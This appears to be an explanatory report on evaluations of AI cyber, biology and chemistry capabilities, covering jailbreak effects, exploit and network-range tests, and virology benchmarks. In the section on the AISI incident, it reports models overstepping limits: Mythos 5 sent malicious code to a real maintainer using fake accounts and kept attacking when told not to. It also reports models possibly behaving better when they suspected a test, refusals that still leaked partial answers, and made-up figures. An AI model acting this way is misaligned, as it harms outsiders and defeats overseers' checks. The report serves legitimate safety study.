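The comparison with o3 is already out of date. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without biology filters, and they beat every human expert score on its tests of knowledge. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. If so, today's best open-weight models are probably much more capable than o3, and OpenAI's reassuring result doesn't apply to them.

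More recently, NIST published a test of exploit writing that compares Kimi K3, an open-weight model, with American closed models whose outer safeguards were off. The test measured the models without further training, but an attacker could train Kimi K3 further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case testing after hostile retraining as necessary before any open-weight release. The Singapore Consensus cautions that it remains unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously.

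A developer could try to make the loss permanent by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss and saw no clear drop in its biology scores. Stricter filtering may work better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on open-weight protein models, which are much narrower than chatbots. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) concludes that filtering weakened the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but that further training could sometimes undo the effect.

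### Small losses over many steps

A tax of 7.7% sounds minor, but it adds up over a long procedure. Without a jailbreak, the earlier ten-step example, with independent errors and 95% accuracy per step, comes out right about 60% of the time. Now suppose a jailbreak takes 7.7% off the accuracy of every step. Each step is then right about 87.7% of the time, and the whole procedure about 27% of the time:

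(0.95 × 0.923)¹⁰ ≈ 0.27

The jailbroken model gives less than half as many complete, correct answers. With the 2% loss from the strongest attack, about 49% of answers would be complete and correct, and with Haiku's 33.1% loss, about 1% would be. The 95% is invented, and a score on separate multiple-choice questions isn't the same as accuracy per step, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly small losses add up. The same process may explain part of the 40% loss in Anthropic's agent test, though the researchers didn't check.

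But errors often aren't independent. A model may get every step wrong when it misreads a request and still do as well as ever on the requests it reads correctly. If the jailbreak only made the model misread 7.7% of requests, the success rate would fall from 60% to about 55%. Haiku's trouble understanding the questions looks more like this case, so compounding its loss ten times would exaggerate the damage.

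The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. If the user spots and fixes half of the wrong steps, the jailbroken model's success rate rises from 27% to about 53%, close to the model's rate with no jailbreak and no checking. A user who can't spot a bad step by reading it has to test it. That can take weeks and use up materials in a laboratory, but it can take seconds with software, because the attacker only has to run the code.

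## Exploit code, which can be checked by running it

Code is the easiest kind of hazardous output to check, because a program can detect a failed exploit without an expert's help. Testers can measure success directly instead of asking a grader how convincing an answer looks.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

Suppose a model reads a calendar app's code and reports that the app mishandles 29 February. The report may be a false alarm, because another part of the app might correct the date first. To prove that the flaw is real, someone has to trigger it, for instance by entering the date and watching the app crash.

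A crash is a nuisance, but attackers usually want to control the app. An exploit uses the flaw to make the app do what the attacker chooses. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any instructions on someone else's machine. Many crashes never give an attacker that much control. A reliable exploit also has to work nearly every time, including on computers set up differently from its author's.

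Testers don't need to read the code to check whether an exploit gains control of its target. In a capture-the-flag challenge, they hide a piece of data, the flag, where only a successful attacker could reach it. The model passes only if it retrieves the flag, however fluently it explains the flaw.

A model can do well on the early steps of an attack and still fail at the last one. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did this in a NIST test. TechInformed reports that it scored 32%, ahead of 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 failed because it lacked the ability, since its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

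Running an exploit shows whether it works on the tester's copy of the software. It may still fail on a newer version or on a computer with extra protection.

### Why rare successes are enough

Cheap checking makes even an unreliable model useful. Take a harmless programming task: write a program that draws up a school timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. Suppose a model gets this right in 5% of its attempts. Someone asks for 60 programs, runs them all and lets the computer look for clashes. The chance that at least one program works is:

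1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

On average, three of the 60 programs will work, and running them all on a computer identifies the working ones in moments. Someone who can't run the programs and has to pick one has only a 5% chance of picking one that works, however many the model writes.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Real attempts often fail for a shared reason. Suppose half of all tasks are beyond the model, and it succeeds in 10% of its attempts at the other half. Its average success rate is still 5%, but with 60 attempts at each task it would solve only about half of them. If the model always solved 5% of tasks and never solved the rest, 60 attempts would be no better than one.

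The check also has to be reliable. If it wrongly passes one bad timetable in ten, about six bad programs get through along with the three good ones, so most programs that pass are wrong. Exploits usually allow a stricter check, because the attacker either gains control of the test machine or doesn't.

The jailbreak tax matters less when outputs are easy to check. If a jailbreak cuts the success rate from 5% to 4%, a 20% tax, the attacker needs 74 independent attempts instead of 59 for a 95% chance of at least one success. Even the 92% loss that Nikolić and colleagues saw in maths would only raise the number to about 750. That many attempts would cost more and give the developer more activity to detect through account monitoring, but they wouldn't require more skill.

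### From known flaws to unknown ones

In April 2024, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. An agent is a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself. The researchers gave their agent 15 known flaws in real software to exploit, with a public description of each and up to five attempts per flaw. It exploited 87% of the flaws, and about 40% of its individual attempts succeeded.

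Without the descriptions, the agent exploited only 7% of the flaws. GPT-4 could often turn a flaw someone else had found into a working attack, but it could rarely find flaws itself. This limited the danger, because software makers usually fix a flaw once they know about it, and the attack then works only on systems without the fix.

By 2026, models were also finding zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which OpenAI's model found and exploited several zero-days in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed them. Astra's successful runs were also much cheaper, assuming the same price per unit of text. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to the affected companies and organisations, and its account omits the technical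 details because some of the flaws may still be in products people use.

OpenAI calls its formal threshold for this level of ability "Critical". A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the threshold and said that OpenAI had strengthened its protections as a result.

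The benchmarks are becoming too easy to measure the full extent of models' abilities. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the public benchmark behind NIST's overall estimate for Kimi K3.

Some people doubt that high benchmark scores mean much outside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered so dangerous that it launched a programme worth more than $100 million to help secure critical software. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but the two models could both be dangerous. Finding out whether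 they are takes a harder test than a set of separate exercises.

### Breaking into a simulated network

To take over a company's network, an attacker has to chain many steps across many machines, and one working exploit may only get them into the first machine. The UK's AISI tests whether models can do this by having them attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges, as agents. It switches off the developers' cyber safeguards for these tests, which Anthropic describes as standard practice for cybersecurity evaluations.

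AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025. AISI then gave it The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

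Those averages don't show whether any run finished, and an attacker who stops at step 22 hasn't taken over the network. But a model that finishes three runs in ten will probably succeed soon if the attacker can keep trying.

Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before those systems, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack the equipment itself. AISI also capped the amount of text the model could process in each run. Performance was still improving at the cap, and AISI expected a higher cap to produce better results.

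*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview a month later, and it completed both ranges. AISI has since built harder ranges, including one called Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Reported | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
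| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that rate. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

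AISI had built a weak path into its earlier ranges for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the Zero Energy range has stronger security controls and no planted route. Its designers had also worked out the likely threats to the network in advance, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Any path the models found was therefore one that security professionals had left by accident, which is much closer to the problem a real attacker faces.

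*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides applying known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

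GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and luck can't explain a difference that large.

### What a range leaves out

AISI warned in April that its ranges lacked active defenders and some common defensive tools, and that models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

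Zero Energy closes part of that gap. Its security controls are stronger, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching. A setup error also gave the model a head start. The range shows that the model can find its own way through a carefully designed network, but not how often it could do so with people trying to stop it.

Active defenders matter because they take away the free attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the attacker noticed and shut out, and otherwise the attacker can try again. The attacker then succeeds before being caught only a third of the time:

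0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 0.33

The numbers are invented to illustrate a real limit, which no budget for further attempts would raise. If failed attempts had no consequences, the same attacker would eventually succeed almost every time.

How much this helps defenders depends on what the attacker can test in advance. Anyone can test exploits on their own copy of a popular browser, where failures set off no alarms. A company's network is harder to copy, because an outsider doesn't know which machines are on it or how its staff have set them up. The repeated-attempts calculation therefore fits exploits for common software better than it fits the takeover of a particular company.

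RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that future tests should include active defenders, since models may soon solve every passive range. It also reports that one model built on the progress a different model had made against a target, which saved time and money. A company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may therefore be easier to attack than a range that is reset for every run.

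These models also had no safeguards to jailbreak, so the results don't reflect any performance lost to jailbreaking. Anthropic's biology agent scored an average of 40% lower when jailbroken, but that figure may not apply to hacking, where an agent can run its code and correct its mistakes.

Someone who does have such a model doesn't need to follow instructions to carry out an attack, because an agent can do it for them. In AISI's tests, the person named the goal and provided the starting access and the computers. Setting that up takes some knowledge, but much less than carrying out the attack by hand.

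### Malicious code aimed at real people

In July 2026, a model that AISI was testing acted against people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models internet access, partly so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

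Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

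Nobody had asked the model to attack outsiders. It was trying to solve the challenge, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went beyond what was permitted in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The incident shows that a model with its cyber classifiers off will write malicious code and try to use it on a real target. It is weaker evidence that the attack was correct and complete, because the code never became part of the project and the plan depended on persuading a stranger, which a model can't test by running a program.

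AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations in October, after sharing their findings with each other. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, adding more and more information showing that the maintainer was a real person. Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged, when asked separately, that an attack would harm someone, but it continued to attack in every sample. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

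They then tested eight models on 100 other simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, compared with 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Because a simulator supplied the results, these rates measure only attempts, not how many of the attacks would have worked.

The rates are also hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. The newer Claude models more often suspected a test of their conduct, which could explain some or all of their improvement. When Mythos 5 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, which suggests it would have attacked more often if the obstacles had been smaller.

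AISI says the models it used in the July test aren't commercially available in that configuration, so ordinary customers can't easily recreate the test's conditions. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the vetted customers who can use Mythos 5 receive it without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. Without those classifiers, protection depends more on Anthropic's vetting and the model's own behavior.

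## Virology protocols and laboratory troubleshooting

A virologist may wait days to find out that an experiment has failed and must then work out why, whereas an attacker can learn within seconds whether an exploit works. This kind of troubleshooting is hard to learn from books, which is a large part of why some people doubt that a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

### What a protocol leaves out

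A protocol is the written procedure for an experiment. Troubleshooting one means working out which step caused an unexpected result and what to change. For example, if a student spreads baker's yeast on a plate and nothing grows, the yeast may have been dead, the plate may have been too hot, or the yeast may just need another day. The protocol won't help, because it describes only what happens when everything goes right, but a teacher who has seen fifty blank plates may recognize the cause immediately.

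In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the author, a virologist, recalls getting this kind of help during a PhD by taking pictures of cells and pages of a lab notebook to colleagues with two to twenty years of practice in the technique. Virologists share much of this know-how in lab meetings and hallway conversations rather than in textbooks.

This is tacit knowledge, and only some of it is physical. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, single out somatic tacit knowledge, the experimental skill people gain by doing the work. A steady hand with a pipette is somatic, but knowing what a blank plate usually means is something people could write down, even if few do. A language model can't give anyone a steady hand, but it may well have learned the non-physical kind of knowledge from remarks scattered across papers,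 patents and online forums.

### A test built from virologists' own problems

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure this. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (nearly six on average) and asked them for problems from their own lab work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker must identify what went wrong or what to do next.

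The 68 contributors submitted more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each one without knowing who had written it. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions with a web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they got right. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

The test covers dual-use virology methods and some closely related ones, but SecureBio left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous. Virologists use all the techniques every day for legitimate work. A high score therefore shows general skill at practical virology and is little direct evidence of an ability to help make weapons.

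For a human comparison, SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas of expertise they had named. The virologists could use the internet and averaged 22.1%, which seems low for specialists.

Part of the explanation is the scoring. Each question offers several options, and the respondent has to pick out all the correct ones. If there are five options, a virologist who judges each one correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right only 22% of the time:

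0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22

On hypothetical questions with five options each, someone who judges 90% of the options correctly would score 59% if mistakes are independent. A moderate difference in judgement can therefore become a large difference in scores.

The answer key also reflects the consensus of a few virologists, and individual virologists often disagree with it. SecureBio thinks the models do well because they were trained on so many experts' views that they can reproduce the consensus better than any one expert.

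### Scores in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's o3 scored highest in SecureBio's 2025 results. Each virologist had answered a different set of questions, so SecureBio also compared o3 with each of them on that person's own set, and o3 outscored 94% of them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already outscore the median virologist when it was released in February 2024, but SecureBio discovered this only about a year later.

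In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period.

Scores have kept rising. Of the models SecureBio had tested by April 2026, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and the early version of GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist. The other 2026 figures below are Anthropic's measurements of its own models.

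| Who took the test | Reported | Score on the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own areas | 2025 | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.5, early version | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | 59% |

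Small differences in score between models mean little. Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56% before Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run the test, but Mythos 5 scored higher after the update. The choice of questions affects scores more. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on the full test but 71.9% on the text questions in Anthropic's jailbreak study, which also used more generous settings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses another version with 279 questions, and gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 that need no image.

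When Anthropic blocks a virology question in Fable 5, it uses Opus 5 to answer instead. Opus 5 scores within four points of the strongest Claude model on this test, so the switch probably makes little difference in everyday troubleshooting. Opus 5 has its own safeguards against more dangerous requests.

Open-weight models have also outscored the experts. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four of them on 101 text questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%, nearly twice the experts' 22%. The other three scored between 24% and 27%, too close to the experts' score to establish a difference. Meta hadn't retrained any of the models to bring out dangerous abilities.

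OpenAI's advisers judged that even the retrained gpt-oss couldn't give novices meaningful help. If they were right, a model can score far above virologists on the VCT and still be of little use to a novice who wants to do harm.

### Why a high score settles so little

Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly on these benchmarks probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. They consider the VCT much more informative than most biology benchmarks because it targets practical knowledge that people rarely write down. Even so, they hesitate to conclude from questions of this type that a model would help amateurs.

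Ho and Berg found that by June 2025 most public biology benchmarks were saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the benchmarks to tell them apart. The VCT was an exception, and models can still score higher on it, but it no longer works as a warning sign. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it matches the experts' 22.1%. All the Claude models it compares now exceed that, including some it considers safe enough to release with lighter protections, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 39.7%.

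Models may also have less room to improve on the test than their scores suggest. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key. Some of those disagreements could be due to the virologists' mistakes, in which case a model would lose marks for answering correctly.

Some question formats also inflate the models' scores. Meta and a group of outside experts wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions about laboratory work relevant to biological agents. gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% on the set where each question has one right answer and 42.2% on the set where several answers can be right. It scored 25.0% on a separate open-ended test, which asks a model to find the mistake that would make a protocol fail. The three tests use different questions, so the format may not explain the whole drop.

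The VCT also allows only one answer to each question, with no follow-up. Cai (2025) acknowledges this limit in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's tests. In a laboratory, people change something, look at the result and ask again, and a model that was right the first time may be wrong later.

An expert has also chosen which details to include in each question, whereas the student with the blank plate might not think to mention how warm it was. SecureBio accepts part of this objection but replies that manuals, tutorials and the same chatbot can get a beginner to the point where they are stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems virologists think people are least likely to solve without experienced help.

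None of this involves laboratory work. Ho and Berg noted in 2025 that developers' tests didn't include laboratory work either, which is expensive to study. SecureBio asked some VCT participants whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, though all said they didn't currently use language models in their work.

### What developers found with the safeguards off

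Developers also ask how far a model without safeguards could help someone through a whole project. Anthropic's answer changed in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Before the release, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the helpful-only and standard versions over three days. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) states that these experts saw substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

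In a separate planning trial, people who used Opus 4 without safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8, and every participant had a critical failure, so Opus 4 had not clearly exceeded the threshold.

Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Opus 4 anyway, including safety classifiers. It calls these protections AI Safety Level 3 and intends them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons. The company described the step as a precaution, because it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 was such a model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which did worse in the same tests, without them. Ho and Berg judged the precaution largely justified, even though they thought the existing tests gave no strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur.

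*How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that by April 2025, OpenAI had reversed an earlier assessment and concluded that its models were approaching its "High" level of risk. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that summer, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, it applied the safeguards for that level even though it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

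Anthropic's new classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The company disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. These figures aren't evidence that anyone asked for or received help with a weapon.

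In its February report, Anthropic said it was significantly uncertain how dangerous Opus 4 and its successors are. The company doesn't know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and its tests use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. It expects that a non-expert would need guidance over weeks or months, with dozens of queries. If so, a jailbreak that works only once or makes the answers less accurate would be of limited use for virology, and the main threat would be one that keeps working and preserves the model's accuracy. Anthropic isn't certain of this either, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone.

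By 2026, the harder question was how much models could help experts. Anthropic wrote in June that an unsafeguarded Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought the weaker Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who lacked the necessary ability, and was unsure how much the model might speed up experts.

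Anthropic reached a similar verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, which test the design of a complex process from start to finish. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. In the summary of the system card, it judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It is less certain in the detailed section, where it says that it is hard to be fully confident and that it treats the model as having this ability as a precaution.

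The red-teaming sessions show why the scores and the verdict don't fully match. Mythos 5.1 produced optimistic plans, reassured users about practical obstacles, and readily revised the plans when challenged. Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic science fellows also tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, and reviewers rated their plans as only marginally feasible because the protocols had significant gaps. The fellows reported that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. Anthropic adds that the helpful-only version used in these sessions may make such errors more often than the released model.

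Anthropic plans to retire an automatically graded DNA design test because it increasingly doubts that a passing score means the design would work biologically. The grader may reject some valid designs and accept others that would fail.

Outsiders have checked little of this. The *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace rare experts. But it objects that the conclusion rests on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten specialists, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological results.

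SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 as an outside evaluator, and three of its researchers spent about 22 hours talking with the unfiltered model. The model usually discussed concepts but withheld practical detail, which SecureBio expects to limit its help to novices more than its help to experienced people. In SecureBio's automated tasks, however, the model's answers sometimes began with a refusal and then supplied part of the solution as a "safer" alternative. A grader that searches for refusal phrases would have recorded those answers as safe.

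The model did not refuse any of the VCT questions. The questions describe routine work, and someone with the same problems wouldn't need a jailbreak to get an answer.

### Can the missing skill be put into words?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that developers' safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the skills people assumed only practice could teach. They contend that what a person needs to succeed in a technical project can be put into words, and that current models can do this accurately, so a motivated user could learn much of it from a model. They conclude that models can already guide such users in developing biological weapons.

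To show that words can be enough, Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also examine past efforts to document virus production step by step. From these examples they list elements that lead to success in technical work, all of which a language model can describe.

One success is weak evidence because it leaves out everyone who tried something similar and failed. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to virology, where the material is alive and can die for reasons that no instructions mention. Skeptics would add that no description can replace hands-on skill. Ho and Berg think this last objection is somewhat overstated, since virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses treat hands-on skill as one obstacle among several rather than the main one.

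Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a virology task chosen as a test case. They report that all three gave accurate instructions and guidance. But the evidence consists of conversations, and a procedure that reads well can still fail in the lab. If the much newer Mythos 5.1 still gets quantities wrong by a factor of ten, the 2024 models probably made similar mistakes, and a single such mistake could ruin months of work.

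The evidence that models give accurate answers has become stronger over time. Cai reports that GPT-4o roughly matched the median virologist on the VCT, and the best models now beat all of the virologists. SecureBio has tested some model-written protocols in a laboratory and confirmed that they worked. These were separate tasks, so they don't show that a model can get a whole project right.

Accurate output from a model doesn't mean a novice could succeed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that information is only one requirement, and that nobody is harmed until someone has physically made, tested and released a biological agent. The paper also judged that chatbots added little to what was already on the internet. That assessment covers models that are now two years old, but the physical steps are necessary whichever model is used. Laboratories are expensive to equip, and virologists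 quoted by Ho and Berg say it is difficult to acquire one unnoticed.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) responds that automation and outsourcing may make equipment and materials easier to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help people overcome the difficulty of getting them. Ho and Berg add that many people already have access to a suitable laboratory.

Brent and McKelvey's argument is strongest for trained biologists from another field. They have the manual skills, the laboratory and the judgement to question a doubtful number, and may lack only the advice of a colleague who knows the particular technique. The VCT measures how well models give that advice, which is where they have improved most clearly. A novice would also need the skills, the laboratory and the judgement. Brent and McKelvey want new benchmarks that test whether a model can guide a user through every element of a project, which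 would measure the help a novice needs better than separate questions about what went wrong.

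## Chemical synthesis routes

A synthesis route is a series of reactions that turns available substances into a desired one. Chemists have published routes to a vast number of medicines, dyes and other useful products, so a language model's training data contain many of them. A model can therefore write a convincing route in response to a new request, but the route may not work.

### Why a mostly correct route can fail completely

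Each reaction in a synthesis route starts from the product of the previous one. If only the third of six steps is wrong, the last three are useless and the route never yields its final product. A grader who marked each step separately would still give the route five out of six.

Even a correct route loses material. The yield of a reaction is the share of the possible product that the chemist actually gets. If six reactions each have a yield of 70%, the yield of the whole route is:

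0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

If one of the six steps fails completely, the yield is zero. Even when every step is right, most of the material can be lost. The earlier ten-step calculation covered only the chance that every step is right.

Leftover ingredients and by-products stay mixed with the product and can spoil the next reaction, so the chemist has to remove them. The reaction's equation lists what goes in and what comes out, but not how to separate them. The chemist also needs a way to confirm what is in the flask, because a failed reaction can leave something that looks like the intended product.

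Scale is a separate problem because large vessels lose heat less easily. A vessel ten times as large in every dimension holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the surface area, so each litre has a tenth as much surface through which to lose heat. A reaction that stays cool in a small flask may therefore overheat in a large one. Chemists also have to synthesize the whole quantity, because a chemical can't be grown from a small sample as a virus can.

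Making a dangerous substance without being hurt by it also takes equipment and practice. A model can correctly describe every reaction in a route and still leave the user with all of these problems.

### Two tests from 2023

OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 with outside specialists, including chemical weapons experts, before releasing it in March 2023. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI* (Gaulkin, 2023) reports that OpenAI concluded a key risk was the model's ability to find obscure public information and put it in terms a non-expert could follow. This would mainly save time. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, said GPT-4 didn't really seem to provide the scientific steps that come after obtaining materials.

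Neither OpenAI nor the testers Gaulkin contacted would describe specific tests, and nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other search methods.

In the same year, Daniil Boiko, Gabe Gomes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a GPT-4 system that plans and runs chemistry experiments. In their dual-use tests, it complied with four of 11 requests. With so few requests, the true compliance rate could plausibly be from about one in ten to seven in ten. The compliance rate also doesn't measure how many of the answers were correct.

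### What chemists found in 2026

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 contains the fullest public evidence on chemistry. It describes two exercises in which chemists used a helpful-only version of the model.

In the first, specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model and rated its uplift at or near the level of a knowledgeable specialist, which was higher than the biologists' median rating. The model was most useful for comparing options, following established procedures, correcting known failures, and practical planning that a scientist might overlook.

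The second exercise was a trial with ten PhD chemists who weren't weapons experts. Seven worked with the model and three had only the internet. Outside experts graded their written plans. Anthropic reports that the model gave significant uplift over the internet-only group, and that most ratings were moderate. The plans looked plausible but relied on untested physical assumptions, and the model couldn't solve the problems of scaling up.

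A trial this small can still be informative. If the model made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 120 chance that every chemist with it would outscore every chemist without it. But the published results don't include individual scores, so readers can't tell how much the two groups overlapped. Three people are also too few to show what chemists can usually do with the internet alone.

Participants in both exercises found errors that matter a great deal in a synthesis:

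- The model made arithmetic mistakes, including in working out how much of each ingredient a reaction needs.
- It couldn't reliably write or check the notation that chemists use to specify a molecule.
- Its estimates of the same quantity changed when someone asked again.
- Its instructions for scaling up were so general that only a trained chemist could have carried them out.

Users also couldn't tell which numbers to trust, because the model presented figures with the same confidence whether they came from a source, were estimated from other values or were made up. The only way to tell was to recalculate them independently, which used up some of the time the model saved.

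Automatic graders can also miss errors. In a January 2026 study, keyword rubrics caught 10.5% of the errors planted in chemical procedures, and a comparison method caught 50.9%.

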